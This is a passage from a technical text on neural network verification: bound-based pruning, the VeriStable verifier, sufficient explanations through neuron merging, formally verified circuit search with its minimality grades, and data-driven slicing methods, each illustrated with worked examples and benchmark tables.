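A wide domain contains more of the inputs to be studied, but fewer neurons are stable in it. This tradeoff affects the total time. In a hypothetical case with 1,000 images, computing the ranges and pruning takes 2 seconds for any domain. Pruning for the global domain shortens each analysis by 5%, and pruning for a small box around one image shortens that image's analysis by 50%.

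| Method | Total if one analysis takes 10 s | Total if one analysis takes 1 s |
|---|---|---|
| No pruning | 10,000 s | 1,000 s |
| One network for the global domain | 9,502 s | 952 s |
| A separate network for each image | 7,000 s | 2,500 s |

Pruning separately for each image is best for long analyses, but for short ones it takes longer than not pruning. With many inputs, separate networks are better roughly when the pruning time is less than the additional saving per input, which is 5 − 0.5 = 4.5 seconds in the first column and 0.45 seconds in the second.

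Narrow input domains are the better choice when bounds are quick to compute. REDNet's bounds are quick enough that it can build a new network for every property. Sharing one network across properties matters more if the ranges come from an exact method that runs for hours.

One can also do both, and start the pruning for each image from the network already pruned for the global domain. For example, take the reduced formula for y₁ and a box of radius 0.1 around x₁ = 0.8 and x₂ = 0.3. There x₁ − x₂ lies between 0.3 and 0.7, so h₃ is always on and

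y₁ = x₁ + x₂ + 1 + (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₁ + 1

Only one connection is left in this box.

A study of one image usually also covers nearby images, and all of these must lie in the domain the network was pruned for. For example, the restricted MNIST domain contains only images whose pixel values add up to at most 320. An image with a sum of 318 belongs to it, but if each of the 784 pixels may rise by 0.02, the sum could reach 333.7. A robustness proof on the pruned network would therefore not cover all the permitted changes to this image.

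### Robustness proofs

When a verifier splits a robustness proof into cases by assuming that a neuron is on or off, other neurons may become stable in some of the cases, as h₄ does when h₃ is on.

Duong and colleagues built a verifier, VeriStable, that looks for neurons it can prove stable during the search. If 20 neurons are still unstable in one case, the verifier may have to consider up to 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations of states. Proving three of them stable reduces this to 2¹⁷ = 131,072.

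Before splitting another neuron, VeriStable can narrow the ranges of up to 64 undecided neurons, using a mixed-integer description of the network that includes the current assumptions. It starts with neurons whose range has an end close to zero, since a small improvement may be enough to make them stable. It would try g₁, with a computed range of −1.5 to 0.5, before h₃, with a range of −1 to 1.

Duong and colleagues measured the effect on 51 hard MNIST problems with a limit of 900 seconds each. The baseline was their earlier verifier, NeuralSAT.

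| Version | Problems solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| NeuralSAT | 4 | 867 s |
| With the search for stable neurons | 6 | 833 s |
| With parallel search | 14 | 713 s |
| With both | 38 | 431 s |
| With both, and restarts when the search is slow | 48 | 330 s |

Finding stable neurons helped a great deal with parallel search but little without it. VeriStable can work on up to 4,000 cases at once, so when fewer cases remain, each step covers a larger share of them. α,β-CROWN solved 40 of the same problems. That comparison favours VeriStable because the benchmark excluded every problem that α,β-CROWN or another leading verifier, MN-BaB, had solved within 200 seconds.

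The average share of neurons that VeriStable stabilised was low and varied widely. It also fell as the search went on, partly because the program tries the most promising neurons first.

Pruning beforehand complements the search for stable neurons by removing those that are stable in every case. The search then handles neurons that are stable only under an assumption and so have to stay in the network. Exact pruning preserves the outputs throughout the domain, so it avoids Duong and colleagues' objection that earlier methods based on stability changed the network and therefore did not verify the original.

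### Sufficient explanations

A sufficient explanation of a prediction is a set of inputs that, when fixed at their values, keeps the predicted class the same however the other inputs vary within a given distance. The standard search starts with all inputs fixed and tries to free them one at a time. Each time, a verifier checks whether the class could change, and if it could, the search fixes that input again. At the end, freeing any one of the inputs that are still fixed would allow the class to change.

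Suppose again that the example network raises an alarm when y₂ is at least 0.8, which requires x₂ − x₁ ≥ 0.3. At x₁ = 0.1 and x₂ = 0.9 there is an alarm. Each input may vary by 0.4 within the domain, so x₁ lies between 0 and 0.5 and x₂ between 0.5 and 1. The smallest possible differences are

only x₂ fixed: x₂ − x₁ ≥ 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4

only x₁ fixed: x₂ − x₁ ≥ 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4

neither fixed: x₂ − x₁ ≥ 0.5 − 0.5 = 0

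Either input alone is therefore a sufficient explanation, and the search returns the one it tries to free last. All these checks concern y₂, which depends on only four of the 17 connections. Exact pruning for y₂ does not change the result of any check, so the search finds the same explanation on the smaller network.

Bassan and colleagues reduce the network further by merging neurons with interval biases, so that each score becomes a range containing the original score. Let t be the predicted class and j any other class. An explanation is sufficient on the merged network if the lower bound for t is above the upper bound for j for every permitted input. It is then also sufficient on the original, because

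original score of t ≥ lower bound for t > upper bound for j ≥ original score of j

The paper's definition also accepts equal bounds, which would leave a tie possible.

An explanation that fails on the merged network may still be sufficient on the original. In the alarm example, h₄ lies between 0 and 1 when both inputs vary, and merging it into the next bias gives y₂ a range of 0.5 to 1.5. If we reused this merged network for every check, we could never prove the alarm, even with both inputs fixed, because the bias would always contain the full range. But when only x₁ varies, h₄ lies between 0.4 and 0.9, and a new merged network gives y₂ a range of 0.9 to 1.4, which proves the alarm. Bassan and colleagues therefore build a merged network for each query.

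If the proof fails, the program takes an input for which the merged network allows another class and runs it on the original network. If the original also predicts another class, the freed input goes back into the explanation. Otherwise the program splits some of the merged neurons and tries again. It begins with 10% of the neurons and adds 10% at each step, up to the full network if needed. The final explanation is therefore the same as in the standard search. Once a size has worked, the program uses it for the next query too, because the queries become harder as more inputs vary.

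The next table compares average times for 100 images. It also gives the average number of pixels left in the explanation when the search stopped at a time limit.

| Collection | Time, standard search | Time with merging | Time limit | Pixels left, standard search | Pixels left with merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 208 s | 122 s | 100 s | 409 | 204 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,838 s | 1,181 s | 1,000 s | 449 | 308 |
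| GTSRB | 23,504 s | 10,235 s | 10,000 s | 502 | 231 |

Merging shortened the search by 36% to 56%. Changing the network size during the search also worked better than fixing it in advance. Within the MNIST time limit, keeping 10% of the neurons throughout left 507 pixels in the explanation, keeping 50% left 286, and keeping 90% left 373. Queries on small networks are fast but fail too often, while queries on large networks take too long.

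The gain was smaller in some other networks. The MNIST classifier above uses sigmoid neurons, many of which have nearly constant outputs. In a ReLU version with a 20-second limit, merging reduced the explanation only from 440 to 380 pixels. Bassan and colleagues state that the benefit grows in larger models with more nonlinear activations, but their test on three CIFAR-10 networks of increasing size doesn't show this, as the time savings were 29%, 25% and 29%.

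Two faster methods, Anchors and SIS, use sampling to check explanations. Anchors took about a second or less per image, but its explanations were actually sufficient for only 3% to 25% of the images, depending on the dataset. SIS's explanations were sufficient for at most 22%.

Bassan and colleagues build a new merged network for each query and do not reuse it. One could add exact pruning before the search. Every query about an image concerns inputs from the same box around it, so any neuron that is stable in that box is stable in all the queries. One pruned network could then be used for up to 784 queries for an MNIST image or 1,024 for a colour image. This would help in ReLU networks but not in sigmoid ones.

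### Circuit search

In research on how neural networks work, a circuit is a part of the network that is enough to reproduce a particular behaviour. Researchers test a circuit by patching all other components, which means replacing their values with constants or with values from other inputs. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) uses a verifier to find circuits that stay close to the original network over whole boxes of inputs.

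A verifier normally answers questions about one network, so Hadad and colleagues combine two. The first is the original, and the second is a copy in which every component outside the circuit returns 0. Both receive the same input. The verifier then has to prove that

|original score − circuit score| ≤ tolerance

for the correct class and every input in the boxes.

Another version tests whether the circuit still works when the removed components take values other than 0. The circuit receives one fixed image, while the original network can receive any input from a box around that image. The combined network replaces the removed components' values with values from the original network, and the verifier checks whether the output stays within the tolerance for every input in the box.

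The search starts with the full network and works back from the last layer. It removes one component at a time and restores it unless the verifier can prove that the score stays within the tolerance. If a query takes more than 45 seconds, the component is also restored.

Hadad and colleagues check each candidate circuit with α,β-CROWN, which computes bounds, but they do not use bounds to shrink the network before the search. A first pass with bounds could avoid some of these checks. Setting an always-off neuron to 0 changes nothing, so the search could remove it without running the verifier. Their search took 612 seconds on average on an MNIST classifier with 34 neurons outside the input layer, or about 18 seconds per neuron.

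This would save fewer queries in their convolutional image networks, where the components are whole filters. In the CIFAR-10 network, a filter in one of the later layers produces 64 values, and all of them would have to be 0. The pass could still delete individual neurons from both copies to speed up each query. Merging active neurons, as REDNet does, would be less suitable because it creates new neurons, and a circuit should consist of parts of the original network.

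### How small a circuit is

"Minimal" can mean several things for a circuit. Hadad and colleagues distinguish four grades, from weakest to strongest:

| Grade | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | At least one component is essential |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single component breaks the circuit |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components breaks the circuit |
| Cardinally minimal | No other working circuit has fewer components |

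For a network with n components, a binary search finds a quasi-minimal circuit with about log n queries. Repeating the one-at-a-time search until nothing changes gives a locally minimal circuit but can take about n² queries. Such a circuit may still be larger than necessary. Hadad and colleagues give the example

ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) + x = x for x between 0 and 1

Removing any one of the three terms changes the result, so the network is locally minimal. But removing both ReLU terms together leaves x, so it is not subset-minimal.

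One pass of the search finds a subset-minimal circuit if adding components to a working circuit can never break it. This property, called monotonicity, fails in the example just given, since x works alone but x + ReLU(x) does not. Hadad and colleagues prove that monotonicity holds for a stricter test, which requires the circuit to work for every input in one domain and with patched values from any input in another. The second domain must include the first, and the network must be able to produce any combination of values that its neurons take on different inputs.

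The last condition is demanding. The example network fails it, because h₃ and h₄ can each reach 1 but never on the same input.

Interval ranges avoid this problem if the test lets every removed neuron take any value in its range, independently of the others. When we put a neuron back into the circuit, its value still lies in that range, because interval bound propagation allows for every combination of source values. The test had already covered that value, so a circuit that passed before still passes. But the test also includes combinations that never occur, which may make the circuits larger.

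To look for the smallest possible circuit, Hadad and colleagues find groups of components whose removal breaks the network. If the test is monotonic, every working circuit must contain at least one component from each group, so no working circuit can be smaller than the smallest set that does. For the 34 neurons of the MNIST classifier, checking all groups of up to three takes 34 + 561 + 5,984 = 6,579 queries. For some of the 50 images they tested, the one-pass search had found a circuit whose size equals this lower limit. These circuits are the smallest possible if the test is monotonic.

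### Comparison with circuits from samples

Hadad and colleagues compared their method with a search that checks the tolerance only on sample images. They ran both on small groups of images and then used the verifier to test whether the circuits found by the sampling search also worked in a box around each image. TaxiNet is a network that helps steer an aircraft on the ground.

| Network | Components | Sampled circuit: size | Sampled circuit: works in the whole box | Verified circuit: size | Verified circuit: search time |
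|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 72 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 2,971 s |
| MNIST | 34 | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 612 s |
| GTSRB | 48 | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 991 s |
| TaxiNet | 8 | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 180 s |

The verified circuits work in the whole box by construction, and they were only about one to three components larger than the circuits found by sampling. The sampled searches took less than half a second, so the guarantee required thousands of times more computation. The networks are far smaller than those most circuit researchers study.

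How often the sampled circuits fail depends on what they have to preserve. In the MNIST test, the score of the correct class was allowed to change by up to 2. When the circuits instead had to preserve half of the correct class's original lead over the runner-up, 73% of them worked in the whole box.

Wider boxes again left fewer neurons to remove. When each MNIST pixel could change by up to 0.05 instead of 0.01, the average verified circuit grew from 15.8 to 28.8 of the 34 neurons, and the search took 1,700 seconds. None of the sampled circuits worked over the wider boxes.

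### Choosing connections from data

Other methods choose connections by their effect on data. An early example is *Dynamic Slicing for Deep Neural Networks* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2020), which applies dynamic program slicing to neural networks. Program slicing, which Mark Weiser introduced in 1981, finds the statements in a program that can affect a chosen variable. Static slicing considers every possible input, as activation bounds do, while dynamic slicing considers particular runs of the program.

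NNSlicer, a program by Zhang and colleagues, first runs the training data through the network and records each neuron's average value. It then runs the inputs of interest and measures how far each neuron departs from its average. Working back from the chosen outputs, it keeps the neurons and connections that contribute most, which form the slice. This took about 40 seconds for one input on the image classifier ResNet10 and 550 seconds on the larger ResNet18. Running inputs in batches reduced the times to about 3 and 40 seconds per input. When Zhang and colleagues kept only the slice for some of the classes, accuracy on those classes could stay above 80% without retraining.

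NNSlicer can leave out connections that could change the output but hardly do so for the inputs of interest. Suppose x₂ is larger than x₁ in all the data for the example network. Then h₃ is always 0, so it never departs from its average and is left out of the slice for y₁. Pruning with bounds over the full domain has to keep h₃. But the slice is not guaranteed to preserve the output for other inputs. At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, leaving out h₃ lowers y₁ from 3 to 2.

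Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits*, used data to prune small language models for particular tasks. They trained the models with most weights fixed at zero, so each neuron had few connections. For each task, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string in code, they then searched for a small set of components that still performed well with every other component's value set to its average. This can isolate the mechanism for a task even when the other components are active and could affect the output, which bounds alone cannot do. But good performance on sample texts does not prove that these components match the full model on every text of the same kind.

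Sampled data can also be used to propose circuits for a verifier to check. In the MNIST networks of Hadad and colleagues, with pixel changes of up to 0.005, the verified circuits contained on average 2.6 neurons that the sampled circuits lacked, and only 0.7 neurons appeared in the sampled circuits alone. A verifier could therefore start from the sampled circuit and add neurons until the proof succeeds, which might take fewer queries than removing them one by one from the full network. For language models, even a single check would be difficult because bounds on attention are so loose.
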